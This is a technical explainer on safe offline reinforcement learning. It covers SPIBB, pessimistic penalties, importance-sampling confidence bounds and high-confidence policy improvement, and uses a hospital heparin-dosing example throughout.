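
"Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline and has nothing to do with the resampling method of the same name. Laroche and colleagues illustrate step 4 with four actions:

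| Action | Estimated value | Baseline probability | Enough visits? | SPIBB | Relaxed variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | No | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | Yes | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 | No | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Action 4 has the highest estimate, but it has too few visits to gain any probability. Action 1 has the lowest estimate, but it keeps its probability of 0.1 because it also has too few visits. The relaxed variant lets an uncertain action lose probability but never gain any.

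The theorem for the standard version states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's true performance is no more than ζ below the baseline's, where

ζ = (4Vₘₐₓ/(1 − γ)) · √((2/N∧) ln(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ)) − G.

G is the new policy's gain over the baseline in the estimated model. The first term allows for errors in the estimated performance of both policies, so it has a 4 where the bound on Q had a 2. In terms of the earlier definition of safety, ρ₋ is the baseline's performance minus ζ. The theorem rules out any loss only if G is at least as large as the first term.

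The formula depends on the threshold the user chose and not on the rarest action in the data, because the new policy copies the baseline for state-action pairs with few visits. The proof treats each stretch of copied decisions as one long action, whose outcome can be read directly from the records. It requires that the baseline produced the data and that its probabilities are known. Doctors don't write down their probabilities, but *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021), which extends the method to several objectives, reports that later work proved an estimate of the baseline can be enough.

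Copying also preserves the baseline's faults. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) object that SPIBB assumes the baseline is safe, and they add a shield that removes actions with too high a risk of reaching an unsafe state. If doctors occasionally give a dangerous dose, SPIBB without the shield will keep giving it just as often, because SPIBB copies the baseline on rare actions.

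### The threshold in theory and in practice

Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves, which sometimes went in the wrong direction. The baseline's performance was 0.4 and the best possible was 0.6. They generated 100,000 random data sets of each size, trained a policy on each, and averaged performance over all runs and over the worst 1%.

Ordinary reinforcement learning, which finds the best policy in the estimated model, beat the baseline on average but sometimes produced terrible policies. Even some large data sets contained certain state-action pairs only once or twice, and a lucky outcome there could mislead the algorithm. With thresholds between 5 and 100, SPIBB matched or beat the baseline even in the worst 1% of runs, except that it fell slightly below the baseline with low thresholds and only ten trajectories. The relaxed variant did even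 better in most tests, although the theorem doesn't cover it.

The theorem doesn't explain these results. For this grid, with γ = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and a threshold of 20, the first term of ζ is about 126. Returns can't exceed 1, so the bound is too loose to guarantee anything. Reducing that term to 0.1 would require a threshold of about 32 million visits per pair.

Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, reduced this number by changing the proof and leaving the algorithm as it is. They treat each transition as a chain of yes-or-no outcomes: the patient moves to the first possible state or doesn't, and if not, to the second or not, and so on. With only two outcomes at each step, the factor 2^|S| disappears. The table gives the thresholds that the two formulas require for γ = 0.95, returns up to 1, and δ and ζ both at 0.1, if nothing is known in advance about the estimated gain:

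| Problem | Original theorem | Yes-or-no chains |
|---|---|---|
| 25 states, 4 actions | 32 million | 17 million |
| 100 states, 4 actions | 100 million | 21 million |
| 750 states, 25 actions | 680 million | 31 million |

The original requirement grows roughly in proportion to the number of states, while the new one grows only with the logarithm of that number. Wienhöft and colleagues tighten the bound further by replacing the concentration inequality with an interval designed for yes-or-no outcomes, but for 100 states it still requires more than 10 million visits per pair, which they call infeasible in practice. Most of what remains comes from the factor 32/(ζ²(1 − γ)²), which is 1.28 million before it is multiplied by the logarithm. This factor reflects the long horizon and the small permitted loss, so counting states more tightly can't remove it.

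Users therefore treat the threshold as a tuning parameter. At zero, SPIBB becomes ordinary reinforcement learning, and at infinity it returns the baseline. In between, it is a sensible rule for when to trust the data, and it works well in experiments. But at the thresholds people use in practice, the guarantee, which holds with confidence 1 − δ, allows too large a loss to be useful.

Outside knowledge can reduce the number of visits needed. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025), Engelen, Pérez and Suilen pool the visits of state-action pairs known to share the same probabilities, such as moves on an icy grid where the chance of slipping is the same everywhere. They also remove actions that can't be optimal whatever the unknown probabilities are. On some test problems, each technique reduced the data needed by a factor of about 100. With pooling, however,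 one wrong estimate affects many pairs, and the worst runs sometimes fell further below the baseline than with plain SPIBB.

Engelen and colleagues point out that all these losses stayed within the permitted ζ, but this is weak reassurance because ζ can be large. In a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors with a threshold of 200, ζ was about 41. If each round is worth one point won or lost, no two policies can differ by more than 40 points, so any possible loss would have been within ζ. Raising the threshold to 1,000 brought ζ down to about 19. In another test problem, a simulated taxi, ζ was about 2,895.

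### Pessimism

SPIBB is one of a family of methods that are pessimistic about whatever the data do not cover. They exist because an algorithm that picks the highest of many noisy estimates tends to pick one that is too high. In the 18,750-pair problem, an action with four visits and an average of 1.0 looks better than one with 400 visits and an average of 0.75. Their lower bounds are −0.30 and 0.62, so an algorithm that ranks actions by lower bound picks the second.

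A common way to apply this to sequential decisions is to subtract a penalty from the reward of each action:

R̃(s, a) = R̂(s, a) − κ/√N(s, a).

Here R̂ is the average recorded reward, N is the number of visits, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. The Bellman equation carries the penalty back to earlier decisions, so the algorithm also avoids actions that lead to states with few recorded visits.

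Choosing κ is difficult. In the tests by Laroche and colleagues, the theoretical value was about 100, but 0.003 worked best in practice, and a penalty that small is no longer a confidence bound. At 0.004 the policy was too cautious to approach the goal, and at 0.002 the penalty had almost no effect. Even at 0.003, which gave very good average results on the grid, some runs on small data sets ended well below the baseline.

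Pessimism also doesn't guarantee an improvement over the baseline. One method in the same tests selected the policy with the best performance in the worst model consistent with the data. The resulting policy stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of heading for the goal. Its return was predictably zero, while the baseline, which entered less familiar squares, averaged 0.4. A similar hospital algorithm might choose a mediocre treatment with thousands of records over a better one with a few dozen, even if doctors already use the better one successfully.

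SPIBB avoids this by being pessimistic only about departures from the baseline. A softer version, which Satija and colleagues build on, gives each state a budget for change:

Σₐ e(s, a) · |π(a | s) − π_b(a | s)| ≤ ε.

Here π_b is the baseline, e(s, a) is the uncertainty about an action and ε is now the size of the budget. The policy can shift a lot of probability between well-recorded actions but only a little towards uncertain ones. The softer version did better in experiments, but Wienhöft and colleagues report that its theoretical guarantee relies on an assumption that rarely holds.

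### Neural networks and the loss of counts

All of these methods need a table of states that recur. If the state includes a patient's exact clotting time, weight, age and blood pressure, hardly any state occurs twice, so nearly every count is 0 or 1. The hospital can sort patients into 750 groups to raise the counts, but the guarantee then depends on all patients in a group responding alike.

A neural network takes the measurements directly and estimates values for states and actions it has never encountered. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes the usual danger, which is that the learned policy may choose actions that are rare in the data, where the value estimates are extrapolations. When the Bellman equation uses these estimates to compute others, the errors spread. Common remedies keep the policy close to recorded actions or train the network to give unsupported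 actions lower values. They can work well, but they don't by themselves produce a bound with a stated δ.

Laroche and colleagues replaced counts with *pseudo-counts*, which sum the similarity between the current state and each recorded state where the same action was taken. In a simulated helicopter task with continuous position and speed, a standard neural-network method trained on 10,000 to 30,000 recorded steps did much worse than the baseline. With pseudo-counts, SPIBB improved on the baseline on average, and once the threshold reached 8, it did so even in the worst 10% of runs. But a concentration inequality requires samples with the same mean, and samples from similar states may not have the same mean. Similarity also depends on the distance measure the user chooses. If that measure gives little weight to recent surgery, records of patients who haven't had surgery will raise the pseudo-count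 for a patient who has just had an operation. Some driving systems instead measure uncertainty by the disagreement among several networks, which isn't a count of evidence either.

Engelen and colleagues cite a recent version of SPIBB that keeps the table but avoids solving all of it. It uses Monte Carlo tree search to simulate possible futures from the current state. This allows much larger state spaces, but most methods with an improvement guarantee still require discrete states.

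*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) addresses neural networks directly. It studies algorithms that learn a compressed description of the state along with a model of what happens next, and it identifies two ways this can go wrong. In the first, the current policy almost never enters some region, so errors there barely affect the model's average accuracy. In the paper's example, the model predicts a reward of 20 in a region where the true rewards are negative, and the best policy in the model goes straight to that region.

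The other failure comes from the compressed description. Suppose the doctors almost always keep the heparin rate unchanged, and patients with and without a recent operation then have the same average return of 0.70. Telling the two groups apart would barely improve a network's predictions of returns under the doctors' policy, so the network may not learn to do it. If it then estimates that raising the rate usually helps, it will raise the rate for everyone, including the patients for whom this is a mistake. More records of the doctors' usual decisions wouldn't correct this.

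Delgrange and colleagues limit both problems by restricting how far the policy can move in one update. The ratio of each action's new probability to its old one must stay between 2 − C and C, where C is between 1 and 2. With C = 1.5, an action with probability 0.2 can move to anything from 0.1 to 0.3. They prove that repeated updates of this kind never make the policy worse and eventually reach the best one, provided there are finitely many states and each action's advantage over the current policy is known exactly. They also link the gap between predicted and true performance to the model's prediction errors under the current policy. On 57 Atari games, their algorithm matched or beat strong standard methods.

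This advances count-based theory because it deals with the learned description of the state, which SPIBB takes as given. But it solves a different problem from the hospital's, which is to judge a new policy from old records before any patient receives it. The algorithm collects new data after every update, so a hospital would have to treat patients under each intermediate policy.

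## Bounding a new policy's average return from old data

Importance sampling can evaluate a new policy from old records without a table of states or a model of how patients respond. It reweights the recorded hospital stays to represent those the new policy would produce.

Doctors raised the heparin rate for 150 of the 450 patients without a recent operation, with an average return of 0.78, and held it for the other 300, with an average of 0.70. Suppose the doctors' probabilities of raising and holding were exactly 1/3 and 2/3, and a new policy would raise the rate with probability 0.8. The new policy would raise the rate more often than the doctors did, so each "raise" stay gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ (1/3) = 2.4, and each "hold" stay gets 0.2 ÷ (2/3) = 0.3. The average weighted return is (150 × 2.4 × 0.78 + 300 × 0.3 × 0.70)/450 = 0.764, the same as the average for a policy that earns 0.78 in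 80% of cases and 0.70 in the rest.

### Why the weighted return is unbiased

The probability of a whole trajectory under a policy π is a product of the policy's choices and the patient's responses:

Pr(τ | π) = p(s₁) · Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) · P(rₜ, sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

Here p(s₁) is the probability that a stay starts in state s₁. Only the π factors differ between two policies. When the hospital divides the probability under the evaluation policy πₑ by the probability under the behaviour policy π_b, everything about the patient cancels:

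w(τ) = Pr(τ | πₑ) / Pr(τ | π_b) = Πₜ πₑ(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ).

The hospital therefore doesn't need to know how patients respond to heparin, only the probabilities of the doctors' choices, which it would usually have to estimate. The cancellation also works if the records omit part of the patient's condition, as long as neither policy's choices depend on that part.

The *importance-weighted return* is X = w(τ)R(τ). Its expected value under the behaviour policy is

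E[X] = Σ Pr(τ | π_b) · (Pr(τ | πₑ) / Pr(τ | π_b)) · R(τ) = Σ Pr(τ | πₑ) R(τ),

where the sums run over every trajectory the doctors could produce. If those include every trajectory the new policy could produce, the last sum is ρ(πₑ) and the estimate is unbiased. This holds when the doctors give positive probability to every action the new policy might take.

If the new policy sometimes takes an action the doctors never take, some trajectories are missing from the sum. Returns lie between 0 and 1, so the missing terms can't be negative, and the estimate is too low on average. For example, if the new policy stops the infusion for 10% of patients and the doctors never do, the estimate counts those patients' returns as 0. Thomas and colleagues point out that a lower bound remains valid. But if the score counts harm, an estimate that is too low makes the policy look safer than it is. The hospital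 can avoid this by scoring each stay 1 if there was no bleed and 0 otherwise, then computing a lower bound on the average score.

Yeager, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanizing Soundness of Off-Policy Evaluation*, checked this argument with HOL4, a program that verifies each step of a proof. Their example is an insulin calculator that computes a dose from blood sugar and meal size. A fixed formula always gives the same dose in the same situation, so its records contain no information about other doses. Someone has to add random variation to the doses before collecting the records, and might cap that variation for safety. A capped dose has a positive probability of being exactly the upper or lower limit, and otherwise varies continuously between them. Earlier proofs covered discrete doses and continuous doses but not this mixture.

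The verified proof covers all three cases and ends with a Hoeffding bound on the new policy's expected return. It took about five person-months and 10,000 lines, and it revealed no conditions missing from the earlier proofs. Yeager and colleagues left verifying the software for later, so a hospital's program could still compute the bound incorrectly.

### How the weights grow with the number of decisions

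The weight is a product with one factor per decision. If the new policy is twice as likely as the doctors to take the recorded action at each of 20 steps, the weight is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576.

Such weights must be rare, because the average weight is 1. If the doctors raise the rate half the time and the new policy always raises it, only one stay in 1,048,576 follows the new policy throughout, and all the others have a weight of 0. A hospital with 500 stays would almost certainly estimate the new policy's return as 0. The estimator is unbiased because a very rare data set would give an enormous estimate, but this doesn't help a hospital with one data set.

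The *effective sample size* measures how much information survives the weighting:

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ².

If all n weights are equal, n_eff is n. If one weight dwarfs the others, it is close to 1. Since the average weight is 1, n_eff is roughly n/E[w²] in large samples. When the probabilities are the same at every step, E[w²] is the one-step value raised to the power of the number of steps. The table gives n/E[w²] for 500 stays, where the doctors choose "raise" or "hold" with equal probability at every decision:

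| New policy's probability of "raise" | 5 decisions | 20 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 500 |
| 0.6 | 411 | 228 |
| 0.75 | 164 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 42 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 16 | 0.0005 |

Over 20 decisions, a small change of policy reduces the effective sample size, n_eff, by about half, while a moderate change reduces it to almost nothing. Values below 1 mean that 500 stays are far too few. The hospital wouldn't see such values in its own data, because the formula for n_eff can't give less than 1 unless every weight is 0. The largest weights are the least likely to appear in a small sample, so n_eff is often too high. An average weight far below 1 suggests that the largest weights are missing.

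According to *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026), Hoeffding-type confidence bounds depend on the largest possible weight, and Bernstein-type bounds depend on E[w²]. Both quantities grow exponentially with the number of decisions if the policies keep differing by the same amount, which makes the bounds looser.

### Truncating the weighted returns

Thomas and colleagues removed the largest possible weight from the bound by cutting off large weighted returns. For a threshold c, they replace each weighted return X with Y = min(X, c). Theorem 1 in their 2015 evaluation paper applies the empirical Bernstein inequality to the truncated values. With one threshold for all trajectories, it gives

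ρ(πₑ) ≥ Ȳ − √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

with probability at least 1 − δ, where Ȳ and V are the average and sample variance of the truncated values.

Truncation never raises a value, so the expected value of Y is at most the expected value of X, which is at most ρ(πₑ). A lower bound on the mean of Y is therefore also a lower bound on the new policy's performance. The same does not hold for upper bounds, because an upper bound on the mean of Y could be lower than the mean of X. For the argument to hold, the weighted returns must also have a known lower limit, which is 0 here.

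The range in the last term is now c, however large the weights can be. A high threshold widens the margin, while a low one discards real returns and reduces Ȳ. The best value lies in between, but the user can't search for it on the same data that produce the bound. Picking the threshold with the highest bound would tend to select errors that favour the new policy, just as picking the best of 20 dosing rules does. Thomas and colleagues therefore set aside 1/20 of the trajectories, use their average and variance to predict the bound for each threshold, and choose the threshold with the highest prediction. Then they compute the actual bound on the other 19/20. They chose 1/20 from preliminary experiments, without a theoretical basis.

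If the records come from several behaviour policies, the theorem allows a separate threshold for each trajectory. It divides each truncated return by its own threshold before averaging, so all the values lie between 0 and 1.

On the mountain car data described earlier, where the weighted returns averaged 0.191, Theorem 1 gave a 95% lower bound of 0.154. The best of the older bounds, Anderson's, was 0.055. Each trajectory had up to 20 steps, so a ratio of about 2.9 at every step is enough to produce the largest possible weight, which is more than a billion. The best threshold was around 100, where the last term of the formula lowers the bound by about 0.009. The untruncated version of that term accounts for all of the empirical Bernstein bound of −129,703.

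### What certification cost in an advertising study

The second experiment used a simulator built from records of a large company's website. In each trajectory, the policy chose between two classes of advertisement up to 20 times for one user, and each click earned a reward of 1. The existing policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per user and a proposed one averaged 0.086, an improvement of 12%. Thomas and colleagues found these true values by running each policy in the simulator for a million trajectories.

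From 2 million trajectories of the old policy, Theorem 1 gave a 95% lower bound of 0.077 on the new policy's performance, just above the old policy's performance. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22, even with about 20 million trajectories, the most tried. With 5 million trajectories, Theorem 1's bound was 0.0803. The researchers then added a million simulated trajectories of the new policy to the data. The paper prints the resulting bound as 0.81, evidently a misprint for 0.081, since 0.81 would be more than nine times the new policy's true performance.

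The site had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so 2 million trajectories would take a week or so to collect. A hospital with 500 stays has far less data. If clicks are rare and roughly independent, a direct trial using the ordinary empirical Bernstein inequality would certify the same improvement after showing the new policy's advertisements to about 34,000 users. Avoiding the trial therefore required about 60 times as much data. This is worthwhile where old records are plentiful and a bad policy is dangerous, but few medical data sets are large enough.

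The 2015 bound is still in use. *Hi-CoLA* (2026) describes a control system for buses that can leave their fixed route. The system uses computed lower bounds as training labels for a neural network. The network only approximates the bounds, so the theorem doesn't cover its predictions.

### Student's t and the bootstrap

Student's t-test gives a lower bound on the new policy's performance by subtracting t · s/√n from the average weighted return, where s is the sample standard deviation of the n weighted returns and t is about 1.65 for δ = 0.05 and large n. Thomas and colleagues' version of the bootstrap draws 2,000 resamples and corrects the result for skewness.

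The skewed data in their test of these bounds came from a gamma distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 71. The skewness explains why the t-test was too cautious on small samples. A sample average is too high mainly when the sample contains an unusually large value. That value also increases s, which widens the margin and pulls the lower bound back down.

Importance-weighted returns can be much more skewed than the gamma distribution in this test. The gamma distribution's standard deviation is 0.71 times its mean, whereas with 20 decisions and a probability of 0.75 for "raise", the standard deviation of the importance weights is about nine times their mean. The test therefore shows in which direction long upper tails shift the two methods' results, but not how much data the methods need with realistic weights.

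A long lower tail has the opposite effect. In the earlier example, 39 out of 40 patients had a return of 0.80 and the fortieth bled and scored 0, for a true average of 0.78. Suppose the hospital tries that policy on 20 patients. In 60% of such trials nobody bleeds, so every return is 0.80 and the sample variance is 0. The t-test and the bootstrap then give a nominal 95% lower bound of 0.80, which is too high. The empirical Bernstein bound is 0.35, which is correct but uninformative. The t-test and the bootstrap are least reliable when the new policy has a rare bad outcome that is missing from the sample.

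### Estimators with smaller weights

A better inequality can't restore an effective sample size of 6. Several other estimators instead try to avoid the large weights.

*Per-decision importance sampling* uses the fact that later actions can't affect earlier rewards. It weights each reward only by the ratios up to that point:

X = Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ rₜ · Πₖ₌₁ᵗ πₑ(aₖ | sₖ) / π_b(aₖ | sₖ).

In the example with a probability of 0.75, the mean square of the weight is 1.25 for the first reward and 87 for the twentieth. Weighting each reward separately helps when rewards arrive throughout a stay, as they do with clotting times, but not when the only reward is survival to discharge. The estimator remains unbiased under the same condition as before.

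*Weighted importance sampling* divides the sum of the weighted returns by the sum of the weights instead of by n. The result always lies between the smallest and largest recorded returns, so a single huge weight can't produce an estimate of 316. But the estimate is biased. With only one stay, the weight cancels and the estimate is that stay's return, whose expected value is the performance of the doctors' policy. If the doctors do better than the new policy, the estimate is too high on average. Although the bias shrinks as data accumulate, it means the standard inequalities no longer give a guaranteed lower bound. Thomas and colleagues use this estimator to predict which policy will perform best and ordinary importance sampling to certify that policy.

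A *doubly robust* estimator starts from a model's prediction and uses the weights only to correct its errors. For a single decision it is

X = Σₐ πₑ(a | s) Q̂(s, a) + w · (r − Q̂(s, a)),

where the first term averages the predicted value Q̂ over the new policy's actions, and the second uses the action and reward in the record. Suppose the new policy always raises the heparin rate, and the model predicts 0.70 when the truth is 0.78. The third of patients whose rate the doctors raised have a weight of 3, and their returns exceed the prediction by 0.08 on average. The correction averages 1/3 × 3 × 0.08 = 0.08 over all patients, which brings the estimate to 0.78. If the model is right and the weights are wrong, the errors r − Q̂ average zero and the estimate is still right. For longer stays, the estimator applies a correction of this kind at every decision.

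A good model makes r − Q̂ small, which reduces the variance, but the products of ratios remain. The model also makes Theorem 1 harder to apply. When a reward is below the prediction, the correction is negative, and a large weight can make it very negative. The values are therefore no longer bounded below by 0, so cutting off the upper tail isn't enough.

Most confidence intervals for doubly robust estimators rely on large samples. According to the survey *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they require the errors in the estimated weights and values to shrink faster than N^(−1/4), where N is the amount of data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a weaker requirement, under which one estimate may converge more slowly if the other converges faster. Under either condition, the confidence level is exact only as N approaches infinity, and a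 hospital can't use the condition to determine whether 500 stays are enough.

*Marginalised* estimators replace the product along the trajectory with one ratio for each recorded decision. This ratio, ω(s, a), is how often the new policy would reach state s and take action a, divided by how often that pair occurs in the data. In the earlier example, the doctors raise the rate half the time and the new policy always raises it. If both policies lead to patients in similar states, ω is about 2 for "raise" and 0 for "hold" at every decision from the first to the twentieth, so the largest weight falls from a million to about 2.

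The records don't contain ω, because it depends on where the new policy would take patients. It must be estimated from a balance condition, which requires patients in the reweighted data to enter each state as often as they would under the new policy. This approach is valid only if the recorded state contains everything needed to predict the next one, an assumption ordinary importance sampling doesn't need. When the assumption holds, the lowest variance an estimator can reach in large samples grows polynomially with the number of decisions instead of exponentially.

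Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, compared bootstrap bounds from three kinds of estimator on the mountain car task. In each of ten rounds, they drew 300 trajectories from a mediocre policy that acted at random 30% of the time. They trained a new policy on 20 of these trajectories and used the rest to evaluate it. Two of their learning algorithms produced policies that beat the mediocre one. Weighted importance sampling never detected the improvement, but a model fitted to the data and a doubly robust estimator both did, as early as the fourth round for one of the algorithms.

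They recommend estimators that depend less on the behaviour policy, whose probabilities they had to estimate. Mountain car is a favourable case for this advice because its physics are simple enough for a model to learn well. The bootstrap measures how much a model's predictions vary between resamples, so it can't detect a model that makes the same error in every resample. A model of patients is more likely to have such errors.

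### Intervals without trajectory-long products

Feng, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Non-asymptotic Confidence Intervals of Off-policy Evaluation*, found an interval with a finite-sample guarantee that needs neither products of ratios nor the behaviour policy. They work with the value function Q, which determines the new policy's performance. The true Q satisfies the Bellman equation, so for each recorded transition from (s, a) to s′ with reward r, the residual

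Q(s, a) − r − γQ(s′, a′)

has a mean of zero, where a′ is an action drawn from the new policy. The method uses this to rule out false value functions:

1. Choose a large set of candidate functions.
2. Compute every candidate's residuals on the recorded transitions.
3. Combine the residuals into one number, the *kernel Bellman loss*. It is large if transitions from similar states and actions have residuals of the same sign, because chance errors would tend to cancel.
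4. Discard each candidate whose loss is above √(2c ln(2/δ)/n), where n is the number of transitions. With the similarity measure they used, c is the largest possible squared residual of the true Q.
5. Compute the new policy's performance under each remaining candidate. The lowest and highest values are the ends of the interval.

Step 4 keeps the true Q with probability at least 1 − δ, so the interval contains the true performance with at least that probability. The threshold shrinks as the number of transitions grows. The hospital's 500 stays of 12 decisions each count as 6,000 transitions, which don't have to be independent. The doctors may have changed their policy during data collection for unknown reasons. The method requires only that the reward and next state have the same probability distribution whenever the state and action are the same.

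The guarantee now depends on the true Q being among the candidates. If the candidates were unrestricted, the interval would be infinite unless the records included every state in which a stay could begin, because a function could match all the recorded transitions and take any value elsewhere. The usual restriction is that Q must be smooth, so that similar patients have similar values. If every candidate's loss is above the threshold, the true Q is probably missing, but data can't confirm that it is included, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if recent surgery abruptly changes the effect of heparin and the candidates are too smooth to express this, the interval may be narrow but exclude the true average return.

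They tested the kernel method on two simulated balancing tasks and a simulator of type 1 diabetes, with δ = 0.1 and 50 repetitions. The intervals always contained the true value and were much narrower than those from importance sampling with an empirical Bernstein bound. A bootstrap around a fitted value function gave even narrower intervals, but in one of the tasks it missed the true value in every repetition. The kernel method's error rate stayed near zero even when they allowed a much higher one, so its intervals are probably wider than necessary.

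### The bounds of 2025 and 2026

The betting bound of Ryu and colleagues is among the best recent alternatives to Theorem 1 for importance-weighted samples. It works for any non-negative samples that share a mean, so it needs no truncation threshold or held-out data to choose one. Ryu and colleagues designed it for single decisions, but it also applies to weighted returns from whole hospital stays, which meet the same condition.

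For example, suppose the new policy raises the heparin rate at each of three decisions, and the doctors raised it half the time. About one stay in eight then matches the new policy and has a weight of 8. Suppose 50 of the 500 stays match and have a return of 1, while the rest either don't match or have a return of 0. The average weighted return is 0.80. Theorem 1 gives a 95% lower bound of 0.37, even if all 500 stays go into the final calculation. The betting bound is higher, at least 0.46, but still well below the doctors' 0.70.

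*Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) also offers a betting bound to replace empirical Bernstein and describes it as often tighter for skewed importance-sampling data. The bound spreads the gambler's money over a finite set of stakes, and the paper divides δ among all the quantities it bounds. Only the lower-bound guarantee still holds with the betting bound. The paper keeps empirical Bernstein for its other guarantees because they use a margin in both directions.

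Other recent work changes the estimator. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) dampens large weighted rewards gradually instead of cutting them off. In the paper's simulations of single decisions, including some with very long-tailed rewards, this estimator had the lowest bias among the low-variance methods. *PERRY* (2025) builds confidence intervals by combining real and synthetic trajectories. More than ten years after Theorem 1, *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls high-confidence evaluation "relatively underdeveloped".

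*Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) studies behaviour policies whose choices depend on earlier events in the trajectory. Doctors often decide this way, for instance when they remember how a patient reacted the day before. The paper constructs a grid world in which even the best possible test needs a number of trajectories that grows exponentially with the number of steps, and simulations with 4 to 24 steps matched this prediction. The grid world is a worst case, and real records may be easier, but no estimator can avoid exponential growth for every behaviour policy of this kind.

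*Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) proves that, under stronger assumptions, the number of trajectories needed can grow only polynomially. The behaviour policy must be known, the value of every policy must be a linear function of d known features, and the data must cover the states and actions that other policies would reach. The sufficient number of trajectories is proportional to C⁵H⁷d³/ε², up to logarithmic factors, where H is the number of decisions, C measures how well the data cover those states and actions, and ε is the permitted error. With 20 decisions, H⁷ alone is 1.28 billion. The algorithm may need far fewer trajectories in practice, but a hospital couldn't use this theorem to certify a policy from 500 stays.

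## Testing a policy before deployment and refusing to change it

A lower confidence bound is valid for a policy that someone chose without looking at the data behind the bound. The hospital still has to find such a policy, and it has one set of records for both jobs. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues split the records, search for a policy in one part and test it once on the other. With the hospital's 500 stays, the algorithm works as follows:

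1. Put one fifth of the stays (100) in a training set and the other 400 in a test set.
2. For each policy in the search, use the training set to estimate its average return and to predict the lower bound that the test set will give.
3. If the predicted bound is at least ρ₋, score the policy by its estimated return. Otherwise, score it by the predicted bound.
4. Make the policy with the highest score the *candidate*.
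5. Compute the candidate's actual lower bound from the test set. If it is at least ρ₋, return the candidate. If not, return No Solution Found.

The prediction in step 2 combines the average and spread of the weighted returns in the training set with the size of the test set. Suppose a policy's weighted returns average 0.78 over 100 training stays, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Using Student's t, the lower bound from those stays would be 0.65. With 400 stays in the test set, the margin is half as wide, so the predicted bound is 0.71, and the policy has a reasonable chance of beating the doctors' 0.70.

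Only step 5 provides the guarantee. A poor search makes the algorithm more likely to return No Solution Found, but it can't raise the error rate above δ, so any other learning algorithm could replace steps 2 to 4.

### Why only one candidate takes the test

Testing every policy in the search on the same data would make the error probabilities add up, as they did for the 20 dosing rules earlier. Thomas and colleagues (2019) put the limit on the total at min(1, δ|Θ|), where |Θ| is the number of policies in the search. A search over continuous settings covers infinitely many policies, so the limit becomes 1.

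Splitting the data removes this problem. The search can compare millions of policies on the training set because only one of them is tested, and the hospital stays in the test set had no influence on which one was chosen.

This procedure works only if the hospital accepts the test result. If the candidate fails and an analyst adjusts the reward, searches again and tests the new candidate on the same 400 stays, the analyst is running a second test chosen after seeing the result of the first.

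A search on 100 stays can also overfit, which means it finds a policy that suits those particular patients and then fails the test. To limit this, Thomas and colleagues restrict the search to mixtures of a new policy π and the initial policy π₀:

μ(a | s) = α π(a | s) + (1 − α) π₀(a | s).

With α = 0.5, an action that the doctors take with probability 0.4 can end up with any probability from 0.2 to 0.7. The algorithm chooses α by cross-validation. It divides the training set into up to 20 parts, optimises the policy on all but one, and scores it on the part left out. With this procedure, the version that uses the concentration inequality needed 400 trajectories on mountain car instead of 900.

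As a simpler precaution, the 2019 algorithms double the predicted margin during the search, because a candidate whose predicted bound barely meets the limit would fail the real test about half the time.

### Repeating the search as data arrive

The 2015 paper also describes Daedalus, which runs the algorithm in rounds. In each round, Daedalus collects new trajectories with the accepted policy that looks best, adds one fifth of them to the training set and the rest to the test set, and then searches for a new policy and tests it. If the new policy passes and looks better than the earlier ones, Daedalus adds it to the accepted list and empties the test set.

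Emptying the test set wastes data, so the experiments used a variant that keeps it. This variant reuses the test data indirectly, because the first test determines which policy collects the next data, those data shape the next candidate, and the variant tests that candidate partly on the original test set. Thomas and colleagues expect the resulting bias to be small, but the strict guarantee covers the variant only until the policy first changes.

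They ran it on three problems with δ = 0.05 and ρ₋ set to an estimate of the initial policy's performance. The first was a grid of 16 squares that the program had to cross from corner to corner, the second was mountain car, and the third was an advertising simulator built from a large company's records. In all three, the versions that used the concentration inequality needed the most trajectories, and those that used the bootstrap needed the fewest.

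Collecting data in rounds also led to better policies. With 200 mountain car trajectories and either the t-test or the bootstrap, a single search reached an average return of about 0.6, while the repeated version reached 0.7 to 0.86. Each improved policy visits more of the situations that matter to the next one, which tightens the bounds on still better policies.

No bad policy passed the test on the grid or in the advertising problem, and the error rate on mountain car stayed below 0.6%. The advertising result is weak evidence because each version ran only ten times. Ten runs without an error are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate of up to 26%.

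### The erratum of 2017

The guarantee for Daedalus applies to each round separately. The 2015 paper stated that over k rounds, the probability of accepting at least one policy worse than ρ₋ is at most min(1, 2δ). If that were true, a hospital could run the algorithm for years and never face a risk above 10%. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected the limit to min(1, kδ), which follows from the union bound. With δ = 0.05:

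| Rounds | Limit as printed in 2015 | Corrected limit | If rounds were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.64 |

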